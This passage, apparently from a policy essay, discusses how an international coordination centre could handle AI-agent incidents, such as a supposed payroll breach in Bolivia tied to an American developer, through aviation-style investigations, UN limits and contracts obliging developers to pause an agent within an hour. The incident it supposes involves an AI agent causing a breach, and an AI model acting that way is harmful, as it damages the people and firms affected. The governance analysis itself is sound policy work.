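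Civil aviation offers a less confrontational model. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. For the payroll breach, Bolivia would lead, and American investigators would bring evidence from the developer. This arrangement would also need a treaty, but no foreign inspector would have to enter the developer's offices.

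The power to give orders is the hardest power to obtain, and the one a coordination centre needs least. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued in New Delhi that rules have no effect without an agency able to enforce them, according to Digital Watch, but national authorities can do the enforcing. The UN Security Council can impose binding duties on states, but the United States and China could each veto an order aimed at one of their own developers.

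A contract could go a little further than a memorandum by having developers promise to pause an agent within an hour of the centre's request, unless they could show that the agent wasn't theirs. A court might eventually enforce that promise, but not within the hour, so if a developer refused, the duty officer would next have to call an American authority.
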